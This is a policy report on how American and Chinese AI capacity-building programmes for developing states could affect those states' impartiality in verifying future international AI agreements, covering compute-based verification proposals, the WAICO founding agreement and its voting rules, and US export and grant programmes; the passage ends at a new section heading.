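# American and Chinese AI assistance to developing states, and its effect on impartial verification

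## What a state would verify, and what impartial verification means

The United States and China both help developing states acquire artificial intelligence by supplying chips and data centres, training officials and advising on rules. China does part of this through United Nations resolutions and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body whose founders signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The United States works mainly through export promotion, including the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program, and through grants and a supply-chain coalition called Pax Silica. Such help counts as capacity-building when it leaves a state able to do something for itself. The provider state is the one whose government or firms give the help, and the recipient state is the developing state that receives it.

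An international agreement may one day require recipient states to verify AI activity on their own territory, which means checking by agreed methods whether a state or firm is complying with the agreement. A government that relied on the United States or China for its data centres, its staff training and perhaps the first draft of its AI law would have to report on American and Chinese firms. It is not known whether such a government would treat both countries' firms alike, and the question is hard to study.

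### What an agreement might ask a host to check

Most proposals start from compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems, because an inspector can count them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) prefer compute to electricity, which has too many other uses, and to data and algorithms, which take up too little space.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants states to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s (widely used data-centre chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility that the host state declares to an international technical body.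 Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and serial numbers, and it would update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone moving chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get the body's approval. Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until the body had certified their destruction, which would make it harder for a state to hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

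The same draft also covers training runs, the computations that produce or modify a model. Scher and colleagues measure them in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Runs below 10²² FLOP would not have to be reported. Above that threshold, the state would have to report the run before it starts, and inspectors representing the United States and China, both physically present, would have to approve it in writing. New training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would have covered a model already in public use.

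Baker and colleagues set their sights on bigger installations, with thousands of high-end chips running for months. They divide the job into four checks:

- that a declared use of a data centre really took place as the operator described it;
- that the models, data and code involved meet the rules;
- that no undeclared work runs in declared data centres;
- that no undeclared data centres exist.

A cheat needs only one weak check, so the chance of catching him is roughly that of the weakest of the four.

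The choice of threshold would matter a good deal to a small ministry. Many developing states would probably have a handful of sites to watch, or none, under Baker and colleagues' cut-off, but under Scher and colleagues' they would have to find every building with at least three eight-chip servers. Once somebody has found a site, some of the physical work is routine and well understood. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes jointly monitored entrances, through which all chips must pass, and inspectors' own cameras pointed at the racks. Tools for revealing what the chips are computing are much less mature.

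### The state of negotiations in December 2026

No agreement of this kind is in force. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist.

American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade consultations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, around Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements. The White House calls it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the State Council calls it an "AI" dialogue. Both give its purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

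In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the work had begun. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought incident notification was possible and comprehensive governance unlikely. One of them, the technology-policy consultant Paul Triolo, pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents.

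Bessent also announced on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* describes this as an understanding between two leaders and includes no method from Bessent for checking it.

Two other texts from the same autumn are not international verification agreements. The San Francisco Declaration, which the United States and nine partners signed under Pax Silica, concerns supply chains and working groups (Anews, *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains*, 2026). Under the White House's accord with American AI companies, the companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026), but the accord neither binds foreign states nor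 provides for inspections abroad. Researchers are somewhat ahead of governments. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) bring together Chinese and Western scholars to compare methods, but they too conclude that arrangements both sides could accept need more research and testing.

### The path of a declaration

No international inspectorate has ever received an AI declaration from a data centre, so the best available guide is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Convention covers ordinary private industry, as an AI agreement would have to. Each member must also set up a National Authority to deal with the OPCW and other member states, an obligation that the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) lists among the baseline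 measures. An AI agreement would need a similar national authority to collect declarations from AI firms and receive international inspectors.

For a data centre, as for a chemical plant, the process begins when the operator fills in a form. The operator tells the national authority how many chips it has, their serial numbers and what the machines are for. Somebody must first decide who receives the form. A legal document on Indian Kanoon, an online collection of Indian law, describes the chemical version of this task as collecting data "from the industrial units scattered all over the country". An authority that sends the form to every importer of servers will find more clusters than one that sends it only to companies it already knows.

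The authority then accepts the form or queries it. It can compare the count with customs records and electricity bills, or send its own people to look. Botswana's statute, *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* (Botswana Laws), has sections on inspectors and on powers of entry and search, and another that gives police officers the same powers in certain circumstances. The authority can also file the form without checking it, and it is hard to tell from abroad whether it has done so.

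The authority then compiles what it has accepted into a national declaration and passes it on. It chooses how much doubt about the numbers to disclose. It may note that one operator's serial numbers arrived late and in two versions, or it may send the total without the note.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) describes two kinds of international inspection by the OPCW. Some are routine, and others are challenge inspections, which one member can request when it suspects another. A challenge inspection can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the suspected state cannot refuse it. Inspectors still need escorts to meet them, take them to the site and stay with them. Under the START treaties on nuclear arms, an American government agency escorted Russian inspectors around American facilities. An escort can open a locked room at once or delay the inspection by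 looking for the key.

Finally, the inspectorate compares the declaration with what its inspectors saw and reports to the organisation's governing body. The authority has no formal role at this stage, but it will answer follow-up questions, and a good answer can show that a discrepancy was a clerical error.

Scher and colleagues' draft would remove some of this from the host's control. An American and a Chinese inspector would both be present for a large training run, leaving the host little scope to favour either side. The host would have more scope with the register of chips, because inspectors begin with the sites reported to them, though intelligence agencies and whistleblowers may add others. Challenge inspections would also need approval by consensus from an executive council whose first two members are the United States and China. On a plain reading, either provider could block a visit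 to a site in a friendly state.

### The same gap in two data centres

In this report, impartiality means reaching the same finding from the same facts, whichever state's firm owns or supplies the facility. This is a modest standard, because even a useless authority that approved every facility would meet it.

Suppose a recipient state hosts two data centres, one American-supplied and one Chinese-supplied. Each operator declares 2,048 chips, each equivalent to an H100. The authority visits and counts 2,000 at each centre. Each operator says that the other 48 chips failed and went back to the manufacturer.

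The explanation would not settle the matter under the draft treaty, because broken chips still count and nobody may move them without notice. The gap of 48 chips is also three times the cluster size at which the duty to declare begins. Running at full capacity, those chips would pass 10²² FLOP in about two and a half days and the prohibited 10²⁴ in about eight months. But honest operators with ordinary paperwork produce gaps like this too. Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating responses to such ambiguous cases: ask for clarification, investigate, demand more intrusive monitoring, demand a temporary pause, and impose a partial penalty. An impartial authority can stop at any of these steps, provided that it stops at the same one for both operators.

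Now let the state depend on American assistance (the example works equally well the other way round). It can fail in four ways.

**Leniency to the provider's firms.** The authority records the 48 chips as under repair on the American operator's word. If they are running somewhere else, it has missed a violation.

The authority may be too severe with the rival's firms. It asks the Chinese operator for shipping papers, finds fault with them and demands a pause. An innocent firm loses money and may eventually lose the market. Leniency and severity can produce the same difference in treatment, so comparing the two files shows that something is wrong but not which file was mishandled. To determine that, one needs to know how the authority treats a facility in which neither power has a stake.

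**Leaking confidential data to the provider.** Both findings may be correct, but an official copies the Chinese operator's file to the American embassy, or a contractor from the provider state reads it while maintaining the database. The file would be useful to the provider. According to The Straits Times, the US Commerce Department on 16 November 2026 tightened its limits on Chinese access to chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, and a host's records could identify those tenants. Baker and colleagues regard lists of sites and chips as less sensitive than declarations of use, which would contain the model itself, the training code and users' data. Although the definition concerns findings, leaks belong under it because an operator that expects them will declare less, and the authority will then no longer have the same facts about both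 sites. Wasil and colleagues record that the United States rejected a proposed verification method for the Biological Weapons Convention because of concern about proprietary information.

A verification authority can favour one side by leaving some sites unexamined. For example, it might never count the American chips because the site is remote, the staff are busy and the operator has a good name. This failure is the hardest to detect because it leaves no finding to compare and no odd decision on file. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process, and the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a party to it until defectors exposed the work.

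### Bias and incapacity

All four can happen in an office where nobody favours anyone. An authority with four employees and one car will accept explanations it should question, lose control of its files and miss sites. The OPCW expects such shortfalls among its members, and its *National Implementation Framework* guides states in assessing their needs, finding the gaps and planning how to fill them.

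Errors from bias favour one supplier, and better training may only make them better presented. Errors from incapacity should fall about equally on both suppliers over enough inspections and shrink as the state hires and trains people, but they can also favour one supplier if the training was uneven. For example, staff whom American instructors taught to recognise and count American racks may inspect an American data centre in an afternoon but not know how to inspect a Chinese one. The Chinese operator then gets more queries, or fewer visits, without anyone intending it. The authority's findings are not impartial in this case, but the remedy is more training.

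Baker and colleagues argue that a host government can reasonably be expected to notice a violation sooner than an international verifier does, so a failure to report one could indicate complicity. That seems fair for a well-staffed ministry, but the office with one car might miss a violation because it lacks resources, and then be suspected of complicity.

### What evidence there is

A direct test would check whether the findings from a large number of inspected data centres differ depending on who supplied the facility and whose assistance the host receives. No such findings exist because there is no agreement to produce them, so the evidence has to come from related subjects.

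The two providers' programme documents set out what each offers and on what terms, but a recipient may behave quite differently from what the terms suggest. Records of delivered projects help to show who holds the keys and logs, and so who could tamper with a count, but not whether anyone would. Theory and field experiments on inspectors who depend on an interested party give the most direct evidence of how dependence affects inspection, though none of those inspectors works for a state under an AI treaty. Statistical studies and surveys of donor influence cover many countries but measure things very different from counting chips. Arms control has real inspectors and real suppliers, but only in a small number of cases, each with its own politics and none involving a data centre.

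## What the Chinese programme documents offer

China's written offer to developing states consists of a UN resolution, two action plans, several pledges and one treaty. These texts show what the Chinese government wants others to believe about its help and, to some degree, what it intends to do. A clause giving China a say in choosing a recipient's inspectors would be a serious warning, but the lack of one is only mildly reassuring, because a government that hoped for favours from a ministry it had equipped would be unlikely to say so in writing.

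### Resolution 78/311 and the first action plan

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese draft on international cooperation in AI capacity-building. Wang Yi (2024), in *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*, a speech he gave as China's foreign minister that September, counts 143 co-sponsoring states and calls the adoption unanimous, so the United States did not oppose it. A resolution of this kind is a recommendation, so ministries can ignore it and do not have to report on training they accept under it.

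Wang used the speech to announce China's own follow-up, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. It has ten actions under five headings:

- infrastructure: AI and digital networks that work together across borders, which China would help to build, above all in developing countries;
- industry: joint research on models and their uses, a cooperation platform for capacity-building, and open-source communities;
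- people: short and medium-length courses for developing countries, online and in person;
- data: language resources for AI and better data infrastructure;
- safety: exchanges on policy and on the practice of testing, evaluating, certifying and regulating AI.

In Wang's summary, only the heading on people includes a number and a deadline, where he says China would hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. Under the infrastructure, industry, data and safety headings, he says that China "is ready to" work with others but does not say who would pay, what a recipient would get or when.

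The safety heading comes closest to verification. An official who has learned to test a model and certify a product has some of the skills a national authority would need. Wang does not mention counting chips, checking serial numbers or escorting inspectors, which is unsurprising when no agreement requires these tasks. The official would presumably study Chinese practice, in which firms file their algorithms and generative AI services with the state internet regulator. That would be decent preparation for keeping a register of services, but less useful for finding an undeclared computing cluster.

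### Which parts belong to the United Nations

Chinese officials present much of this work as carrying out the resolution, but the UN's own share of it is fairly small. The General Assembly adopted the resolution. Within two months, the Chinese government and the UN Secretariat jointly held the first Workshop on AI Capacity Building in Shanghai, and Wang says that nearly 40 countries took part.

The action plan, by contrast, is Chinese policy. The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building is mostly Chinese policy too. Wang proposed it in the same speech, with Zambia's technology minister in the audience, and China then founded it with Zambia. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal club of states that support a cause. Founding one requires no Assembly vote, and its members take on no legal duties.

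Sometimes a Chinese text appears under a UN heading. China (2025) submitted its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles that Xi Jinping put forward in 2023, to the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development. The commission's name is at the top of the cover page, with a disclaimer further down that the views are the contributor's and not necessarily the UN's.

The distinction has some bearing on impartiality. When the UN Secretariat co-hosts a course, it can see the syllabus and the guest list, and trainees may feel obliged to the UN as well as to China. If China runs the course alone, no outside body has that view, and any sense of obligation to China ought to be stronger. However, a UN logo on the certificate does not prove that the UN chose the content.

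### The later plan and the pledges of 2026

China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. It covers infrastructure, data, safety and training, as the 2024 plan did, and adds technical standards and energy use. Both plans are statements of policy that other governments can choose whether to adopt.

The pledges of July and September 2026 are more concrete. China promised 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and an open-source AI community for BRICS, the group of emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa.

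Five thousand places over five years, spread evenly over the 130-odd members of the Group of 77, the developing states' bloc at the UN, would give each state seven or eight places a year. An authority with only four employees could send all of them in the first year, and every inspector in the country would then have learned the work from the same provider. The effect depends heavily on whether the places go to regulators or to engineers and company managers, who would not carry out inspections.

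The open-source community would probably tie a state to China less closely than a data centre does. A ministry that has downloaded an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run, can keep using it after a quarrel with Beijing. A Chinese-built data centre would be harder to keep running because it needs maintenance and spare parts.

### The WAICO agreement, article by article

The most formal of the Chinese projects is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the July 2025 conference. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese foreign ministry official, said at the time it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

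Twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement in July 2026. They included China, ten African countries, five South-East Asian countries, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* notes that no country had formally announced its membership before the day of the signing. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) names eight more states that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 9 November the Chinese foreign ministry was counting 38 founding members.

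Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of public international law at the University of the Aegean, has published a legal commentary on the agreement. Under the purposes set out in Article 2, members are to develop AI with a "human-centric approach" and make it available to all, cooperate in an open and non-discriminatory environment, narrow the gap in access to AI, and address its risks together.

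Under Article 3, WAICO is to:

- run a platform that matches supply and demand among its members;
- strengthen cooperation on capacity-building;
- align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and make their systems interoperable;
- promote scientific cooperation and an open-source ecosystem;
- promote global AI governance and its convergence with the UN process;
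- cooperate with other international organisations.

Magliveras remarks that these functions overlap with the purposes. The matching platform may be the most consequential of them. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis from a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, notes that most members have limited technological capabilities. Buyers will therefore outnumber sellers, and China will be the biggest seller. A deputy minister who comes to Shanghai for advice on regulating data centres may meet the companies that build them through the same organisation. The International Atomic Energy Agency is a precedent for mixing the two roles, since it both promotes nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, but it has an inspectorate with its own legal powers.

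Article 3 also confines WAICO to civilian AI. If states ever wanted it to help with verification, its remit would not cover military data centres, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft treaty covers any cluster above its threshold. At least one member has already strayed beyond civilian AI in discussion. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that an Iranian diplomat spoke at length about American and Israeli military uses of AI at a meeting in Beijing in November 2026.

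Article 5 creates a Council, where member states make decisions, and a Secretariat to carry them out. The headquarters are in Shanghai. The Council elects its chairperson "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but Magliveras finds nothing on the chairperson's powers and expects the Council's rules of procedure to define them. In many international organisations the permanent staff write the first draft of nearly everything, so who runs the Secretariat will matter at least as much as who chairs the Council. SESEC describes the leadership as still unsettled.

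The main question for verification is whether members must accept inspections or file reports on their AI industries. Magliveras discusses Articles 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 15 and 17 and mentions no such duty. Neither does SESEC or the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), which sums up the organisation's aims as cooperation, governance and the orderly development of AI. Commentators would probably have noticed a power to inspect, since it would have been the most striking provision in the document. A modest reporting duty is easier to overlook, and might appear in an article that Magliveras does not discuss. The treaty text would settle the point, and the Russian foreign ministry has published it, according to *Russia Becomes Co-Founder of the World AI Cooperation Organization*, a report on the Russian business site Klerk.ru.

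Members could still add an inspecting body later, since Articles 5 and 6 let the Council set up subsidiary bodies as it sees fit. But a new committee would not by itself oblige anyone to open a data centre to inspectors. Each host would have to consent, in a further treaty or in some other form.

Article 9 allows WAICO to supplement members' annual contributions with funds from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals, and with revenue from cooperative projects. Magliveras takes the provision on project revenue to mean that WAICO could sell services to members or outsiders. The Council must approve each outside contribution, and no contribution may distort or restrict the organisation's purposes. A manufacturer of AI chips could therefore pay for a course on regulating data centres if the Council agreed, which would depend largely on how strictly it read the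 word "distort".

Members' own dues will follow the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed states. The Council may also take a state's level of development and capacity to pay into account. Magliveras is unsure why the drafters chose the postal model. The Council has not yet set the amounts, so it is not yet known what share of the budget China will provide. The larger that share, the more the organisation will depend on its host.

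Joining and leaving are easy. Any state may apply under Article 10, the agreement sets no criteria, and the Council decides on applications. A member may withdraw under Article 17 by giving at least a year's written notice, but must still pay what it owes. On paper, then, a recipient that came to dislike Chinese influence could leave the organisation in twelve months, though replacing a data centre would take longer.

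### How many votes carry a decision

Under Article 7, the Council must seek consensus. If members still disagree after every effort, a two-thirds majority of those "present and voting" decides, provided at least two-thirds of all members are present. Each member appears to have one vote, and Magliveras describes no veto for China or any other member.

The numbers come from taking two-thirds and rounding up. Two-thirds of the 29 members is 19.33, so 20 must attend. If all 20 vote, two-thirds of them is 13.33, so 14 must be in favour.

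| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 37 | 25 | 17 | 25 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

Magliveras gives 13 votes for the 29-member case and one vote for an organisation of three. He seems to have rounded down, since 13 out of 20 is 65 per cent, which falls just short. But both figures are correct if one member in the room abstains. Of the 19 votes then cast, 13 must be in favour, and in the three-member case only one vote is cast, so one in favour is enough.

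Abstentions change the result because of the phrase "present and voting". The UN General Assembly's rules treat abstainers as not voting, and many other bodies do the same. If WAICO's Council follows this practice, an abstaining state counts towards the quorum but lowers the number of votes needed. Suppose 26 of the 38 members attend and eight of them abstain. Then 12 of the remaining 18 votes carry the motion, which is less than a third of the membership. The Council could prevent this by defining the phrase differently in its rules of procedure.

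A small state that disliked a Chinese proposal but did not want to say so might well abstain, which would help the proposal pass. Blocking it takes nine votes against when 26 members vote, and 13 when all 38 do. Thirteen members could also stay away and leave the Council without a quorum, which might give less offence than voting against.

China needs at least 17 other votes to win in WAICO when a bare quorum attends and everyone votes, so it can lose a vote if one ever happens. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, by contrast, China could block a challenge inspection alone.

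The constraint is much weaker at the start. Under Article 15, three ratifications bring the agreement into force. With three members the quorum is two, and two votes out of three are exactly two-thirds. Two states acting together could therefore overrule the third when the first Council decides the rules of procedure, the financial regulations, the scale of contributions and the admission of new members. Magliveras worries that such a WAICO would amount to a bilateral arrangement.

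China and Russia were the first states to approve the agreement. The standing committee of China's legislature approved ratification on 6 November 2026, in a decision published in Beijing Daily's *Decision on Ratifying the Agreement* (2026). Three days later the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China was the first to ratify, according to Yicai's *China Is First to Ratify the Agreement* (2026). The Russian government then accepted the agreement. Vesti.ru's *Agreement Accepted on Creating a World AI Cooperation Organization* reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed the decree, which instructs the Russian foreign ministry to notify China.

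No third ratification was known by early December. One sentence on Klerk.ru says the agreement entered into force on 26 November, but another gives that date for the Russian decree. The second fits better with only two known approvals, so WAICO probably did not yet exist in law. The November meeting in Beijing, which the Tehran Times calls WAICO's first summit, was presumably a gathering of signatories, since a Council could not yet take decisions under the agreement.

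China and Russia would then need only one more state to start work. They have reason to be patient, because the other signatories can read the early rules before they ratify, and rules that two governments had written for themselves would put off some of those signatories.

### Written conditions and suspected ones

The written conditions are light. WAICO members must pay dues and give a year's notice before leaving. Wang attaches no conditions to the workshops or the rest of the 2024 plan. He does not require governments to buy Chinese equipment, adopt Chinese rules or keep American firms out in return for training. Any such terms are more likely to be in the contract or loan agreement for a particular data centre.

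Critics worry more about the effects than the text, and one worry is technical standards. SESEC compares WAICO with the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure building abroad, and leaves open whether the organisation will be pluralist in practice or lead members to adopt Chinese standards by default. SESEC has an interest in the matter, since European standards bodies compete with Chinese ones, but its concern has some basis in the agreement, which makes aligning technical standards one of WAICO's functions. Ma's remark of 2025 also put the drafting of guidelines first.

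Common standards could make inspections uneven even if nobody intended it. Suppose WAICO members agreed on a form for declaring the contents of a data centre, and the form was designed with Chinese servers in mind. An American operator would leave some boxes blank and add notes to others. A clerk in the national authority would then send more queries to the American site than to a Chinese one, and anyone comparing the two files would see what appeared to be harsher treatment of the American firm. A form based on American servers would have the opposite effect. Members with few engineers would struggle to notice the problem while the form was still a draft.

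The other suspicion is that China would use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. Arindrajit Basu suggested this in a May 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, two months before anyone signed the agreement, so he was making a forecast about a proposal. Magliveras repeats the point but adds that it remains to be seen. He also argues that the UN has produced no binding AI law and has no treaty under discussion, so UN bodies would find it hard to ignore any organisation that did produce binding norms. He thinks WAICO could do this through principles and guidelines, without a new treaty.

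That last step is doubtful, because Magliveras cites no article that lets the Council bind members in their domestic law, and he presents the idea as a hypothesis. Still, non-binding texts can also spread between states. If negotiators of a verification agreement needed a definition of a data centre or a template for a declaration, 38 states that already used the same one would have an advantage in getting it adopted. This would be influence over the rules that every host applied. Only influence over how a particular host applied them would be partiality.

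Chinese officials answer such criticism by appealing to sovereignty and equal participation. Wang wants a mechanism within the UN framework that includes all countries, and he warns against using AI for "maintaining hegemony" and against judging by "one's own values". Respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, which SESEC traces to the 2023 initiative, became one of the foundations of WAICO. Guo said at the November press conference that the organisation would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South. UN Secretary-General António Guterres was sympathetic, calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's initiative and saying that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*.

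The agreement partly supports the Chinese argument. Any state may apply, and China has one vote. In November 2026 China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*, which cites the South China Morning Post. American membership would have given Washington the same vote as Lesotho. But formal equality in the Council does not guarantee equality outside it. At the Beijing meeting Iran asked for fair and affordable access to computing power and models. Sanctions cut Iran off from American suppliers, so it has few alternatives to China. If Iran voted against China, or an Iranian inspector made a finding against a Chinese firm, Iran would run a risk that Brazil might not.

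Sovereignty, too, could either protect or obstruct inspections. A host that takes the principle seriously could object to a call from the Chinese embassy about an inspection as interference in a sovereign decision, but it could also cite the principle to turn away international inspectors. China's own record shows that a state can uphold sovereignty and still agree to inspections. As a member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has accepted challenge inspections in advance.

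## What the American programme documents offer and require

The United States also started at the UN General Assembly, which adopted an American draft, resolution 78/265, by consensus in March 2024, four months before the Chinese resolution. In it, states encouraged one another to help developing countries share in safe and trustworthy AI. That September, the State Department and eight American technology companies launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, with pledges of more than $100 million for access to computing, training and local data. The resolution still stands as a recommendation. The Partnership was a Biden administration project. The present administration has instead built its offer on Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed in July 2025 to promote exports of American AI.

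The change is visible in two programmes from the State Department's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy. In 2024 the bureau advertised a $3 million grant in *Building Capacity for Responsible, Inclusive, and Rights-Respecting Approaches to AI*. In 2026 it advertised $4 million for a programme meant to bring partner countries to the point of buying American technology, and the title no longer mentioned rights or inclusion. However, the 2024 money came from the Countering PRC Influence Fund, so rivalry with China was already a reason for funding the earlier programme.

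American officials wrote the 2026 documents for American companies and contractors, and were blunt about their aims. Chinese officials wrote their resolution, plans and treaty for foreign governments. A Chinese ministry might be just as blunt when briefing its own contractors, so the difference in tone is poor evidence of a difference in intent.

### What is in a full-stack package

The main part of the present offer is the Commerce Department's American AI Exports Program. In the Federal Register (2026) the department invited groups of companies to propose full-stack packages with five layers:

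- hardware, from chips and servers to cloud services;
- data pipelines and labelling;
- AI models;
- security for the models and systems;
- applications for particular uses, such as health care or farming.

An American company must lead each group. The call ran from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Commerce picked the first 33 packages on 16 November, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). American commercial diplomats will offer them to foreign buyers from a "menu". By mid-November the department was calling the programme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now writes "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

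Applications for a second kind of package were due to open on 30 November. Companies can assemble these for a single deal and leave out layers the buyer does not need. A ministry that only wants servers and someone to run them may find this more useful than the menu.

Selected companies can receive introductions to foreign officials, faster review of export licences and referrals to federal lenders. The Commerce Department does not guarantee the licence or the loan, so a government could choose and announce a package and still be waiting for the chips a year later.

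The strictest rules concern Chinese participation. No member, subcontractor or local partner may be based in a "country of concern" or have a majority owner from one. Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains that this currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Local partners are the companies in the buyer's country that install and maintain the equipment and train its users, so a Kenyan maintenance firm with a Chinese majority shareholder could not take part. Commerce will also reject packages that contain Chinese open-weight models. American content should make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, although the department can make exceptions. Companies must disclose any hardware from Chinese suppliers.

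All these rules apply to the seller. Commerce does not ask the buyer to remove Chinese equipment or to promise not to buy more, so a recipient state could well end up with two data centres, one American and one Chinese. It would then have two groups of technicians, and the group at the American site would include nobody from a Chinese-owned firm. A national authority that was short of engineers would probably borrow some from these groups. If it borrowed mostly from one, it would acquire the uneven expertise that can make inspections lopsided even when the inspectors are not biased.

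The Commerce Department has made one concession to buyers that want their own AI industry. Under its National Champions Initiative, a company from the recipient country can be the largest hardware supplier in a package or provide the models. Commerce expects to allow this only in exceptional cases. The country also needs a company that can do the work, so the concession is much more useful to India than to Malawi.

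Training is a minor part of the programme. The Federal Register notice lists "workforce-training or capacity-building components" as one of four items that applicants may add to a proposal. The other three are letters from interested buyers, descriptions of local partners and notes on energy supply.

### Volunteers and finance

The administration announced several supporting schemes at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists them but gives no sums. The Peace Corps, which sends American volunteers abroad, will have a Tech Prosperity Corps to help buyers put AI into public services. The Treasury is starting a fund at the World Bank for countries that have trouble adopting AI. The Export-Import Bank, the International Development Finance Corporation and other agencies have new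 financing programmes. One of these programmes, according to the law firm Pillsbury, is ExportAI, which the Export-Import Bank launched on 21 May 2026 to support exports that Commerce has selected.

Some of these schemes would make a buyer much more dependent on the United States than others. A volunteer goes home after a year or two, but a loan for an American data centre may run for a decade. The buyer's finance ministry would then want the data centre to stay open and earn money, whatever inspectors found there. A Chinese loan for a Chinese data centre would give the ministry the same incentive.

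### The grant for strategies and laws

The State Department's grants are small compared with the hardware deals, but some of the money would fund work with ministries and regulators that might later carry out verification. Three notices from 2026 state what the department wants in return. Each offers a cooperative agreement, under which the department helps run the project as well as paying for it. Each also depends on the money being available, so the sums are best read as upper limits.

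The U.S. Department of State's *Fueling AI Innovation and Adoption (FAIIA)* offers one applicant up to $4 million for 36 months of work. Only American companies and non-profit organisations may apply, preferably with experience in South-East Asia and the Pacific islands. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 each, the whole budget would buy 128 H100 chips.

The winner is to help partner countries write national AI strategies, change their regulations and train a group of local experts. The strategies and governance models must "align with U.S. approaches to AI innovation and governance" and promote alternatives to Chinese ones. Partner countries should adopt export controls and investment screening that complement the American ones. The training of officials should attract American investment "while limiting the influence and adoption of Chinese models and standards".

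The most important suggested activity for verification is one in which the contractor could help a government set up its technology governance bodies, including their mandates, membership and decision-making. If an AI agreement came later, the government might well make one of these bodies its national authority. The contractor that helped draft the body's mandate would have been working for a department that wanted less Chinese technology in the country and opposed "excessive and onerous regulation". The most likely result may be an office that is impartial but useless for verification, because it has no power to enter any data centre, American or Chinese.

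The department will judge the project partly by sales. The contractor must report how many deals it supported, how many involved an American company and what they were worth. It must also report how many people it trained and name each law or policy it helped to draft. State Department officials may review the letters accepting or rejecting trainees, so the US government could influence which civil servants take the courses.

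The notice covers ordinary capacity-building as well as selling. The department wants ministries to keep their AI systems running after the project ends and to rely less on outside consultants. An official who can configure an AI system without help is harder for any supplier to mislead.

### The grant for South Asia

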